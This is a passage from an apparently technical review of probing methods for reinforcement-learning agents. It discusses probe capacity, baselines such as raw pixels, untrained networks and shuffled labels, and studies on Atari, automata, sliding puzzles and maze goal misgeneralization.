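The share of labellings that are separable drops abruptly around the halfway point. For the third layer, nearly every labelling is separable with 5% fewer frames, and fewer than one in 10,000 is separable with 5% more. With the 1,000 frames of the invented example, a probe on any of the convolutional layers could fit labels assigned by coin toss without error, and a probe on the fully connected layer could do so for about 79% of such labellings. With 5,000 frames, probes on the convolutional layers could still fit all or virtually all labellings, but a probe on the fully connected layer would almost certainly fail to fit coin-toss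 labels.

These figures describe the training frames. No probe can predict coin tosses on new frames, so one that has only memorized will fail a properly held-out test. But if frames from the same rally appear in both training and test data, memorizing improves the test score. In agents whose image includes the game score, each rally of a game has its own pair of digits on the screen. A probe could learn which digits go with which outcome and then "predict" the winner of a rally it has already seen. The digits, a conspicuous feature with no bearing on play, would then raise the probe's score, and a wide layer would make this easier.

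When the training and test frames come from different games, a wide layer's extra weights tend to lower its probe's score instead. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if two surfaces that both separate the training points perfectly would put it in different classes. For random labellings, his count implies that almost every new point is ambiguous until there are about two training points per weight, and a third are still ambiguous at four per weight. Reaching four per weight takes about 2,000 frames for the fully connected layer and 51,000 for the first convolutional one. An early layer might therefore look worse than a late one only because the researcher recorded too few frames.

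Cover's numbers are an upper limit for Pong. A frame consists of a fixed background, two paddles, a ball and some digits, so the activations vary in far fewer directions than a layer has units, and the assumption of general position fails. Cover's theory also treats all labellings as equally likely, which is not true of real labels. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, an article on pattern recognition, calls the theory almost useless in practice for that reason. The theory is still useful here as a warning that two "linear" probes can differ greatly in what they can fit.

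There is no clean way to equalize layers of different sizes. For a large image network, Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 random activations per layer, which was a quarter of one layer but less than a four-hundredth of another, and they found no simple "fair" solution. Their other remedy, averaging each feature map over the image, would be worse in Pong because it largely erases the ball's position. Selectivity instead measures the probe's extra capacity directly, as its accuracy on arbitrary labels, and subtracts that from its accuracy on the real labels.

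### Simple or expressive probes

If a probe's capacity causes problems, a simpler probe should help. Alain and Bengio thought it was too early to use probes with several layers, partly because training them can get stuck in a poor solution. Many later researchers have preferred linear probes because a complex probe might work out the property by itself.

Pimentel and colleagues argue for the opposite policy. They take the purpose of a probe to be estimating mutual information, and any probe *q* gives a lower bound on it:

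I(T; h) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | h)

where H_q(T | h) is the probe's average loss on the true labels. The better the probe predicts, the closer the bound comes to the true value, so a researcher should use the best-performing probe available, however complex. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the property or the probe "just learned the task", because a probe can learn the task from the activations only if they contain the information.

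The argument is valid but a poor guide to agents, because a perfect probe recovers everything the activations contain, which in an early layer is close to everything in the image. It would find the ball, its speed and much of the likely outcome of the rally even in an untrained network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence. They conclude that perfect probes would reveal facts about language and nothing about the network, and they urge researchers to study how easily information can be extracted instead. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) also ranks probes by how much information they recover, but acknowledges a gap between this criterion and its actual subject, the structure of the activations.

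They are right, though, that a weak probe can miss information that is there. They also point out that the number of layers is a crude measure of a probe's complexity, since one hidden layer can represent any function if it has enough units. The Atari network supports this point even for linear probes, since one with 12,801 parameters is not simple in the same sense as one with 513.

The definition by Xu and colleagues suggests choosing the set of predictors according to the question. If the question is what the agent can readily use, the natural choice is the set of functions that the next part of the agent can compute. This favours a linear probe for the fully connected layer, because the agent's outputs are weighted sums of that layer's 512 activations. A linear probe suits the first convolutional layer less well, because each unit of the next layer takes input from only a 4-by-4 region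 of the maps and applies the same weights wherever that region lies. A linear probe with a separate weight for every position can therefore extract properties, such as the height of the ball, that no single unit of the next layer can compute. If the question is whether the information has survived at all, an expressive probe is better, because a linear probe can fail even when the information is present.

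The choice of probe may affect comparisons between networks less than it affects the scores themselves. Spiridonov and colleagues repeated some of their measurements with larger, nonlinear decoders. These often recovered more, but in 18 of 20 cases they did not change whether the trained layer beat a random one. Belinkov mentions a few studies in which complex probes scored higher but ranked the networks similarly, though he warns that using selectivity instead of accuracy can change the ranking. The opposing sides also disagree about whether to use arbitrary labels or stripped-down activations as the control, but *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds the two equivalent as long as the control is random.

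Belinkov describes two compromises. One is to report accuracy for a range of probes from simple to complex. The other is to measure minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which increases when the probe needs a more complicated rule. Either would help with a property like the distance between ball and paddle, which a complex probe could find in early layers but a linear probe could find only after the agent had computed it. For the ball's height, both kinds of probe would do well from the first layer on, and neither result would show that the agent had learned anything.

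## Controlled experiments in which the researcher decides which features matter

A probe may find the ball in a Pong agent's activations because the agent needs it or only because it was in the image. Researchers can separate these explanations in artificial tasks, where they decide which features matter. They give several networks the same images but different goals, then compare what the same probe finds in each. The cleanest experiments of this kind use image classifiers. Experiments on agents mostly vary something else, such as how hard it is to work out the task state.

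### What a probe finds before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 pictures of a single object with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, at a random position and angle. They trained networks to name one of these features, the target, using seven of its ten values, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. The features were independent in the training pictures, so the other two did not help predict the target. They used AlexNet, which has convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, like a typical Atari agent, and the much deeper ResNet-50. They then froze the networks and fitted linear probes for all three features to the upper layers.

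They also probed the networks before training, when the weights were still random. A probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified colour perfectly. Shape came next and texture last, both well above chance. Each picture in a second set showed a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Probes on the same untrained layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time, against a chance level of 4.3%. The figure for ResNet-50 was about 25%. Someone who saw only the 60% would probably conclude that training had taught the network to recognise letters.

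Training made the target easier to decode, unless the probe was already perfect, and made the other features harder to decode. It did not remove those features, which probes still identified better than chance. In AlexNet, they were easiest to decode from the last convolutional layer and progressively harder in the fully connected layers. Untrained networks showed the same decline, so training cannot be the only cause. The width of the fully connected layers may also contribute. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed these layers to 29 units for these pictures and left the effect of width an open question. An Atari agent's 512-unit layer has more room for features the agent does not need.

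### Features that predict the same answer

Features of a game are rarely independent, so Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on pictures in which two features always went together. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so either feature alone would give the right answer. Colour was much easier to decode than shape when those two went together, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. Training sometimes made the less decodable feature harder to decode than it had been before, even though that feature predicted the answer perfectly.

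They then made an easy feature compete with a more reliable but harder one. The input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first 16 numbers. Extracting the hard feature from the other 16 required an exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is 1), which no weighted sum can compute. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples, while the researchers varied how often the easy feature matched it from 50%, which is useless, to 100%. To find out which feature a trained network relied on, they tested it on examples where only one of the two still predicted the label.

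When the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard one. If the two features make their errors independently, they disagree in 26 of every 100 examples, and the hard feature is right in 18 of those 26. The best rule is therefore to always follow the hard feature, which is right 90% of the time. The network was capable of learning the hard feature, because it did so from the same number of examples (256) when the easy one was a poor predictor.

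An actor's value estimate might have the same problem. During training, the actor could learn to rely on which side of the table the ball is on and never learn a better estimate based on positions and speeds. Dumas and colleagues suspected something like this in their Pong agent but could not establish it with their probe.

Probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless, but they could reliably decode the hard feature only when the behavioural test showed that the network was using it. Nonlinear probes did little better. Yet probes could recover single numbers from either half of the input with about 80% accuracy, even when the associated feature was useless, so the network had kept some of the information needed to compute the hard feature without combining it. Similarly, in Pong, a good linear probe score for the distance between ball and paddle would be better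 evidence of learning than a good score for the height of either one.

### Features that a network computes equally well

In those experiments, the features competed to predict one label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann removed this competition in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) by training each network to predict several independent features through separate outputs. In their simplest experiment, the easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to predict both perfectly on new examples. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature accounted for.

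Their measure runs in the opposite direction to a probe. A probe predicts a feature from the activations, whereas this regression predicts the activations from the feature. Let *h* be the layer's activations with their averages subtracted, and let *Wf* be the best linear prediction of them from the value of the feature *f*. The share of variance that the feature explains is

R²_f = 1 − E‖h − Wf‖² / E‖h‖²

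where E is the average over inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares over all units. Suppose a layer has only two active units. One is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and the other is 1 or −1 depending on the hard feature. If each value is equally common, the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the variation and the hard one 10%. A linear probe with labels can still read both without error.

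In the trained networks, the two directions in which the activations varied most separated inputs by the easy feature alone. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the directions of highest variance, two were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. The hard feature was still no less important to the network's output. Changing the activations along either feature's direction reversed the output for that feature, and the hard feature required a smaller change.

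A probe trained without labels tends to find whatever varies most, so it could miss something that a capable agent computes perfectly if that feature accounts for little of the variation. If a hard quantity like value accounts for only a small share of the variation, that isn't evidence that the agent lacks it. These shares would be harder to interpret in Pong than in this experiment, because the same variation can be counted toward several features when they are correlated.

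Networks also learn easy features first, so Lampinen and colleagues tested whether learning order caused the gap in variance explained between easy and hard features. They trained some networks on the hard feature until it was fully learned, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another possible cause is that a hard feature can be computed in several ways, each with different intermediate steps. To account for this, they counted the variance explained by every pattern of the four relevant inputs. With all the patterns counted, the gap remained large when networks learned both features together but disappeared when they learned the hard feature first. Learning order and the variety of ways to compute a hard feature therefore seem to explain the gap together. Features present in 10% of training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present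 in half.

A hard feature sometimes accounts for more of the variance in a network's activations than an easy one. With dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, some common training algorithms eventually gave the hard feature slightly more variance. In networks trained to report an object's colour, shape and texture, colour dominated the final pooling layer of plain convolutional networks, but shape dominated in ResNets, even though colour was still the easiest feature for them to learn. When the pictures contained three objects and the labels had only two values, shape no longer dominated in ResNets. Researchers therefore cannot infer which features dominate an agent's activations from how easy those features are to see.

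In a further experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of networks that already computed both the easy and the hard feature. The new label agreed with each feature equally often. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. A value probe could likewise rely on the side of the ball even if the layer contained an equally good predictor that was harder to compute.

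### Agents whose task state is hidden

Unlike the classifiers, which received the right answer for every training example, an agent receives only rewards, often long after the actions that earned them. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tested whether such rewards are enough to teach an agent the state of its task. The tasks are finite automata, machines with a handful of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. In the parity task, for example, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

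At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol, how much time remains, and whether it controls the current step. It never sees the automaton's state and has to infer it from the history. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state ("even" in the parity task) and 0 otherwise.

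Since the automaton is known, Allchin can calculate the best possible success rate. Let V(q, r) be the probability of success from state *q* with *r* steps left under perfect play, let δ(q, a) be the state that follows when symbol *a* arrives, and let *c* be the probability that the agent controls a step. V(q, 0) is 1 for an accepting state and 0 for any other. Working backwards from the end,

V(q, r) = c · max_a V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) · mean_a V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

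Allchin divides the agent's success rate by this maximum. On parity, a perfect player always wins when it controls the last step and wins half the time when it does not, so with c = 0.5 the maximum is 0.75. Random play wins half the time, so its normalised reward is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67.

Most of the agents use a GRU, a kind of recurrent layer, with 128 units. A linear probe predicts the automaton's state from these activations on episodes that it did not train on. Some states are more common than others, so Allchin reports

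recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

where "majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. If that guess is right 40% of the time and the probe 70%, recovery is 0.5. Allchin counts an average recovery below 0.5 as a failure to learn the state.

A low score could also mean that the network cannot represent the state. To rule this out, Allchin trained the same architecture with the correct state as the label at every step. On the main test tasks, the GRU reached 1.00 accuracy, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. So when a GRU agent trained by reward fails the probe, the cause is the training, not the architecture. But a transformer stayed near chance on long parity sequences even with labels, so a failed probe there would be little evidence about the effect of the agent's rewards.

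The choice of probe data also matters, because an agent's own games may contain some states much more often than others, or make the latest symbol a good clue to the state. An on-policy probe uses those games, while an off-policy probe uses random play fed to the same frozen network. Under random play on the parity task, the latest symbol gives no clue to the state after a few steps. An off-policy score is therefore less likely to come from the agent's habits.

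For the main test, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five agents on each with PPO. Of these automata, 103 were permutation automata, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Parity is a small example, in which a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves both unchanged. Because nothing resets the state, the agent has to track it from the beginning. By contrast, in a task where the state is the last symbol, either symbol resets the state, so the current observation is enough.

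| | Fails the state probe | State recovered, reward below 0.85 | State recovered, reward at least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation automata (103) | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other automata (50) | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The failures do not seem to be an artefact of the probe. A nonlinear probe also failed in 103 of the 106 cases, and under random play the linear probe failed on 93 of the permutation automata instead of 86. Allchin chose the mix of automata to include enough hard cases, so these proportions do not estimate how often agents fail in general.

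Only 2 of the 106 failures came with a normalised reward of 0.85 or more. The probe recovered the state on another 26 automata where the agents earned that much, so the state was decodable in 26 of the 28 cases of high reward. In games like these, built so that random play does badly, near-optimal play is therefore fairly good evidence that the agent has worked out the state. A decodable state is weaker evidence of good play, since 21 automata had a decodable state and a mediocre reward. In a separate task, where the sequence had to end in 1000, probe accuracy was 62 points above the majority guess, but the agent earned only 0.41 of the best possible reward.

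Allchin proposes an explanation for why rewards teach these states so poorly. On parity, a single random symbol after the agent's action makes even and odd equally likely at the end. The final reward then carries no information about whether the action was good, unless the agent has already learned to respond to later symbols. For an agent that has not, the average learning signal from an action with *s* steps still to come is at most

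B √|Q| (c + (1 − c)σ)^s

where B limits how strongly one action can affect the weights, |Q| is the number of states, and σ is the factor by which one random symbol shrinks the differences between states. For parity σ is 0, so with c = 0.5 the limit halves with every remaining step and after ten steps is about a thousandth of its starting value. Allchin presents this as a candidate mechanism and does not claim that learning is impossible. An agent that reacts to later symbols escapes the bound.

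The training algorithm also made a large difference. With A2C, a simpler algorithm than PPO, the agents played parity no better than randomly and the probe was at chance, even after five times the usual training. On a task that requires tracking a running remainder after division by 3, the same extra training raised normalised reward from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe's margin over the majority guess from 2 to 34 points. A probe that fails on an agent might therefore succeed after the same design is trained for longer.

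To test the effect of visibility directly, Allchin added a symbol to the observation in the equivalent task with division by 5. The symbol identified the state one time in ten and was random noise otherwise. Adding it raised the agent's reward from about 0.50 to 0.90 and the probe's margin from 14 to 38 points.

### The same puzzle behind different pictures

The state can also be fully visible but hard to recognise. In *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a sliding puzzle with eight tiles and a gap in a 3-by-3 grid. Each tile shows a piece of a photograph, and the agent has to restore the picture. Before training, the researchers draw a pool of photographs, and each episode uses one of them. A larger pool gives each arrangement more possible appearances without changing the rules or the number of arrangements.

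After training, the researchers froze each agent's encoder (the layers that process the image) and trained a linear probe to predict the arrangement of the tiles. The table gives results for PPO and for SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that also learns from stored past experience. Success is the share of puzzles solved at the end of training with photographs from the pool.

| Photographs in the pool | PPO: probe accuracy | PPO: success | SAC: probe accuracy | SAC: success |
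|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.81% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 96.42% | 86% | 97.63% | 100% |
| 10 | 87.84% | 47% | 93.34% | 100% |
| 20 | 66.97% | 12% | 80.74% | 98% |
| 30 | – | – | 66.69% | 47% |
| 50 | – | – | 55.52% | 7% |

Across all the methods and pool sizes, agents with lower probe accuracy tended to need more steps to reach 80% success (correlation −0.81). De Oliveira and colleagues take this to mean that agents learn faster when their encoders capture the arrangement better. But larger pools of photographs make both the probe's task and the agent's task harder, which would produce a correlation even if probe accuracy and learning speed were otherwise unrelated. Comparing agents with the same pool size avoids some of this problem. With ten photographs, PPO and a version of SAC trained on randomly altered images had similar probe accuracies (87.84% and 89.74%), but PPO solved 47%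 of the puzzles and the SAC version solved all of them.

The study reports no probe of raw pixels or of an untrained encoder, so the near-perfect scores for one photograph are not evidence of learning. Each tile has 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, or 2,352 numbers. With one photograph, only nine patches can appear at a given position, and a linear probe on the pixels could easily learn to tell them apart. Even 50 photographs produce at most 450 patches per position, and by Cover's count, a linear classifier could in principle sort that many points in 2,352 dimensions in any way. The decline in probe accuracy is more informative than the high scores, because the arrangement was probably still linearly readable from the pixels and the encoders seem to have made it less accessible.

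Nearly every agent failed completely on photographs from outside the training pool, which de Oliveira and colleagues interpret as memorization of particular images. Fitting a probe on the training photographs and testing it on new ones would help locate the failure. If the probe still recovered the arrangement, the encoder would be working and the fault would lie in how the agent chose its moves.

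### Testing agents where features come apart

A probe can find several features in an agent without showing which one the agent follows. If the features always occurred together in training, the agent's rewards do not show this either. A simple behavioural test is to separate the features and see what the agent does. In a well-known case from the platform game CoinRun, agents were trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the coin was moved, they still avoided enemies and travelled efficiently to that place, but they often failed to collect the coin. A probe that located the coin in the original levels could not have predicted this, because the coin's position there always matched the place the agents went to.

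Ramanauskas and Şimşek's *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a similar case in a maze. In earlier work by Di Langosco and colleagues, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They generally went to the gem, which suggests they had learned to follow colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a smaller maze in which training took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training mazes, and tested each on 1,000 new mazes. Agents sometimes step on one object while heading for the other, so choosing an object 80% of the time counts as a full preference.

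Most agents again chose the yellow gem over the red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, though others still chose the gem. A preference for colour over shape cannot explain this change, because both lines have the right shape and the wrong colour. The reason seems to be that the network receives the image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is bright in both red and green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either channel. The green line would perfectly match what an agent using the green channel had learned to find.

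To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures, trained 100 new agents and gave them a choice between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Differences in how strongly agents favoured green over red accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. The arbitrary choice of colour channel therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour or shape. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had also learned the shape.

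The study used no probes, but it shows two limits on what probes could have revealed. A researcher who probed for "colour" and "shape" would have had no label for the most important distinction, which was between the red and green channels. A probe for either channel might also have succeeded in every agent, because both channels are in the input, even though the agents' choices differed with the random seed. A finding about one agent may therefore not hold for another trained the same way with a different seed, which is another reason for caution about the Pong study.

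If an agent ignores the line's shape, its choices in a maze cannot show whether it never learned the shape or represents it but gives it no weight. A probe for shape could help distinguish these cases if the researcher compared its score with that of a probe on an untrained network.

### From classifiers to agents

The finding most likely to carry over from classifiers to agents is that linear probes can decode conspicuous features even from untrained networks. This depends on the architecture and the images, not on the training method. The exact figures will differ, because a moving ball a few pixels wide is a different kind of target from a large coloured shape.

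It is less clear that agents will strengthen relevant features as classifiers do. The most direct evidence is Allchin's comparison, in which the same GRU learned the state almost perfectly from labels but usually failed to learn a permutation automaton's state from rewards. An agent may therefore fail to learn a hard feature that a classifier of the same design would learn easily. However, the automata have no images, so the comparison does not show whether the agent would represent a visible distraction instead.

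It is also uncertain whether irrelevant features fade in agents. A classifier trains on a fixed set of pictures, whereas an agent's observations change as it learns to play. If the actor and critic share layers, the critic may also preserve features that the actor does not need. De Oliveira and colleagues mention the Distracting Control Suite, a benchmark that adds visual distractions unrelated to the task. Researchers could run a close equivalent of Hermann and Lampinen's experiment by training an agent on such images and probing for both the distraction and the task state before and after training. If agents behave like the classifiers, probes should decode the distraction less accurately after training than before, especially in the later layers, but still above chance.

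## Comparing the probe with baselines: raw images, untrained networks and reshuffled labels

Most researchers who probe an agent did not design its game, so they cannot control which features matter in it. They have to judge a probe's score against a baseline, such as a probe of the raw image, a probe of an untrained network or a probe fitted to reshuffled labels. Each comparison rules out one explanation of a good score but leaves others open.

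### The same probe on the raw image

With an input baseline, which receives the observation *o* instead of the activations *h*, the result of interest is

gain over the input = score(h) − score(o)

If the gain over the raw-image baseline is close to zero, a weighted sum of the pixels was enough to predict the property, and the probe's score is no evidence that the agent learned anything. A large gain means the property became easier to read between the image and the layer, though not necessarily because of training.

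*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies this baseline to language models that play simple games over many rounds. Probes of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, predicted the opponent's strategy, the opponent's type and the game's mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium (random mixes of actions where neither player gains by changing only their own mix). A linear predictor given only the game's observable features did almost as well on the opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting past actions, but stayed at chance on the other two properties. The model may therefore have computed the equilibrium and the opponent's type, but the probe's score for strategy is little evidence that the model represents more than the record of play.

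Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used the baseline on two world models, or learned simulators, of Atari games. A world model learns to predict the next image, and an agent can then practise inside it. IRIS compresses each 64-by-64-pixel image into 16 tokens, and a transformer predicts the tokens that follow. DIAMOND produces the next image by removing noise with a UNet, a network whose layers shrink the image to a small "bottleneck" and then enlarge it again.

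Zhang recorded 10,000 frames per game, took the labels from the console's memory and fitted linear probes with a mild penalty on large weights. He trained each probe on four fifths of the frames and tested it on the rest. The table gives the R² scores for Breakout, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen bounces a ball against a wall of bricks.

| What the probe receives | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
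|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, best layer | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND, best layer | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The pixels alone already give 0.9989 for the paddle and 0.9998 for the score, so the simulators' results for these two, which would otherwise look like the study's best, are not evidence of learning. The ball is the only object in the table for which the simulators clearly improve on the image, and the size of that improvement depends on how one interprets the negative numbers.

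### What a negative baseline means

R² compares the probe's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

A probe that always predicts the average gets a score of about 0. The pixel probe's score of −1.31 means that its squared errors were 2.31 times as large as those of this constant guess. Setting all the probe's weights to zero would have avoided a score this low, so the negative score indicates overfitting rather than missing information.

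A standard result for least squares gives an idea of the size of the effect. If the activations are normally distributed and have nothing to do with the labels, a probe with *d* weights and *n* training frames can expect a score on new frames of about

R² ≈ −d / (n − d − 1)

With Zhang's 8,000 training frames, 512 weights would give −0.07 and 4,096 would give −1.05. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, more than the number of training frames. The ball is also so small that it covers any given pixel in only a handful of frames, so the probe has very little data to fit each weight.

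The gain is therefore at most 0.85 if the baseline is treated as 0, not the 2.16 that comes from subtracting −1.31 from 0.85. A pixel probe with more frames or a stronger penalty might reduce the gain further. The simulators probably make the ball easier to read, but the study does not establish by how much.

The random model is an even weaker baseline, because any network that passed the image through would beat it. It scored about −1.2 on everything, including the paddle, which is almost perfectly readable from the pixels. Hermann and Lampinen found that untrained networks usually keep conspicuous features readable, so a probe should have been able to read at least the paddle. Zhang does not describe the random model, and its four nearly equal scores look like what a probe of pure noise would produce.

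The same problem affects *SkyNet* (2026), a study of an agent for a card game with hidden cards. Linear probes for the player's true score advantage had an R² of −1.062 on the original agent and −0.334 on a version trained to form beliefs about the hidden cards. The paper takes the less negative score as a sign of better alignment with the hidden state. But both probes did worse than a constant guess, and the second may simply have overfitted less. The probes for the number of face-down cards are better evidence, because their scores were positive and rose from 0.748 to 0.845.

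### The simulators layer by layer

In IRIS, the scores barely change with depth. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, R² is 0.83 in the encoder that compresses the image, 0.84 in the first transformer layer and 0.85 in the best one. The ball's position is therefore already readable in the encoder, and the transformer layers, which predict how the game continues, add little. Zhang suggests that the transformer deals with movement instead. Probes for the ball's velocity could test this, unlike probes for positions in a single frame.

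In DIAMOND, the scores peak in the middle of the network. They are as low as −1.45 in early layers, but reach 0.78 in the last stage before the bottleneck and 0.81 in the bottleneck. They then fall to −0.27 in one late layer, where a nonlinear probe still reaches 0.91. Zhang attributes this pattern to the UNet's direct connections from early layers to late ones, which let fine detail bypass the bottleneck, so that only the bottleneck has to hold an abstract description of the scene.

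Layer size may also contribute to the peak. A UNet's layers are largest at the two ends and smallest in the middle, so a linear probe would overfit least at the bottleneck even if every layer encoded the ball equally well. The same late layer scores 0.95 in Pong, which suggests that size is not the whole explanation, but Pong's simpler images vary in fewer ways and so leave less to overfit.

Both simulators track the ball better in Pong, with best scores of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. But Zhang reports baselines only for Breakout, and a probe on raw pixels might also score much higher in Pong, where there are no bricks.

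Zhang also shifted the activations of IRIS along the directions the probes had learned. Larger shifts changed the predictions more (correlations of 0.96 and above), which Zhang takes as confirmation that the model uses these directions. But a larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, so the test needs a comparison with shifts of the same size in random directions.

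### Untrained networks and annotated Atari memory

An untrained baseline is the same probe on the same layer of a network with random weights:

gain from training = score(h, trained) − score(h, untrained)

Probing an untrained network shows what the architecture carries over from the image without training. Anand and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test on Atari games, and their work made most later probing of these games possible. They used commented disassemblies, in which enthusiasts had translated the games' machine code into readable instructions, to identify 308 variables in the memory of 22 games. Pong has six: one for the agent's paddle, one for the opponent's, two for the ball and two for the score. Their software returns the values of these variables as labels with every frame.

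"Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari" introduced a benchmark for comparing methods that learn to encode images without rewards. Each encoder turned an image into 256 numbers, and a linear probe predicted each variable as one of the 256 values a byte can take. Probes were scored by F1, which is 1 if the probe finds every instance of every value and makes no false predictions. On frames from random play, guessing the most common value averaged 0.14 and an untrained convolutional network 0.44. The paper's own method reached 0.68. The same network trained directly on the labels reached 0.82, which serves as a ceiling for judging the other scores. The untrained network did far better on displays such as the score and clock (0.58) than on small objects such as balls and missiles (0.19).

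In an appendix, Anand and colleagues also probed agents trained with PPO for 50 million frames. On frames from these agents' own games, always guessing the most common value scored 0.11 on average, while probes scored 0.38 on the untrained network and 0.27 on the trained agents. The trained agent did worse than the untrained network in 20 of the 22 games, equally well in one and better only in Tennis. They called these results preliminary.

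The Pong agent won every point of its games, yet the probe's F1 was 0.09. An agent can hardly play perfectly without information about the ball, so the low score must be due at least partly to the probe. With 256 separate classes, a prediction that is one pixel off counts as completely wrong. The agent may represent the ball's position accurately enough to play but too coarsely for this test. A regression probe would have been more suitable because it penalizes near misses less than large errors.

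In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent never earned any reward, and F1 was 0.07, against 0.68 for the untrained network. Training on almost no signal seems to have damaged features that the random weights had preserved. An agent that fails to beat an untrained network may have lost information or may hold it in a form the probe decodes poorly, and the baseline cannot distinguish these two cases.

Averages over many variables can also hide which ones an encoder has learned. Contrastive predictive coding trains an encoder to match each moment with later ones, and in Boxing it could do this almost perfectly by reading the on-screen clock. Probes of this encoder scored 0.79 on the clock and 0.04 on the vertical position of either boxer. Probes of an encoder trained to predict pixels scored 0.27 on the clock and just over 0.4 on those positions. Anand and colleagues conclude that contrastive training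 favours features that take many different values, while pixel prediction favours large objects.

Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that nobody had shown a link between scores on such state variables and later success in play. They instead probed pretrained encoders for whether a reward occurs in the current state and which action an expert would take. Across encoders, the reward scores correlated strongly with how well agents built on those encoders later played nine Atari games. These labels are closer to the task, but they need the same baselines because a reward can also be easy to see in the image, as in Pong, where it occurs when the ball passes a paddle.

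The untrained baseline works best when the observation does not display the property. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) compares trained networks with untrained copies. The input is text rather than a picture of the board, so the network has to infer where the pieces are. Probes for the contents of a square had F1 scores of at least 0.97 in the trained networks. In the untrained ones, they scored 0.82 for empty squares and between 0.47 and 0.68 for other contents. The baseline is less decisive in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), where even a random network gives notably higher accuracy for the next two moves than for later ones. This leaves the trained network less room to improve on the baseline for the moves where its probes score highest.

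Higher probe accuracy after training also does not show that the property mattered in training, because training may improve the network's visual processing in general and make everything in the image easier to read. Belinkov describes a control in which researchers train a second network on data where the property never varies, so that it cannot help with the task, and then probe that network. For the score in Pong, a researcher could train a second agent on games whose digits never change. If a probe can then read normal digits from the second agent just as well as from the first, the first agent's probe result does not show whether that agent needed the score.

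### Shuffled labels and control tasks

To find out whether a probe could have reached its score by chance, a researcher can shuffle the labels at random, refit the probe and repeat this many times. If *k* of *m* shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + m)

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) shuffles the labels 999 times to test a probe of a small language model trained by reinforcement learning. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. The shuffled runs averaged 0.50 and never exceeded 0.61. A score above all of them gives *p* = 0.001.

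Such a score can still be unrelated to what the model learned from reinforcement learning. The same study's linear probe for the strategic situation reached 0.686 before that training and 0.684 after it. Shuffling the labels detects chance results, but a probe that reads any conspicuous feature that predicts the label will pass the test easily.

Shuffling labels one by one also says little about what a probe can memorize, because on new data there is nothing left to remember. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore made the random labels consistent. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and probed it for parts of speech. In their control task, every distinct word receives one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by recognizing the word and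 remembering its tag. The measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

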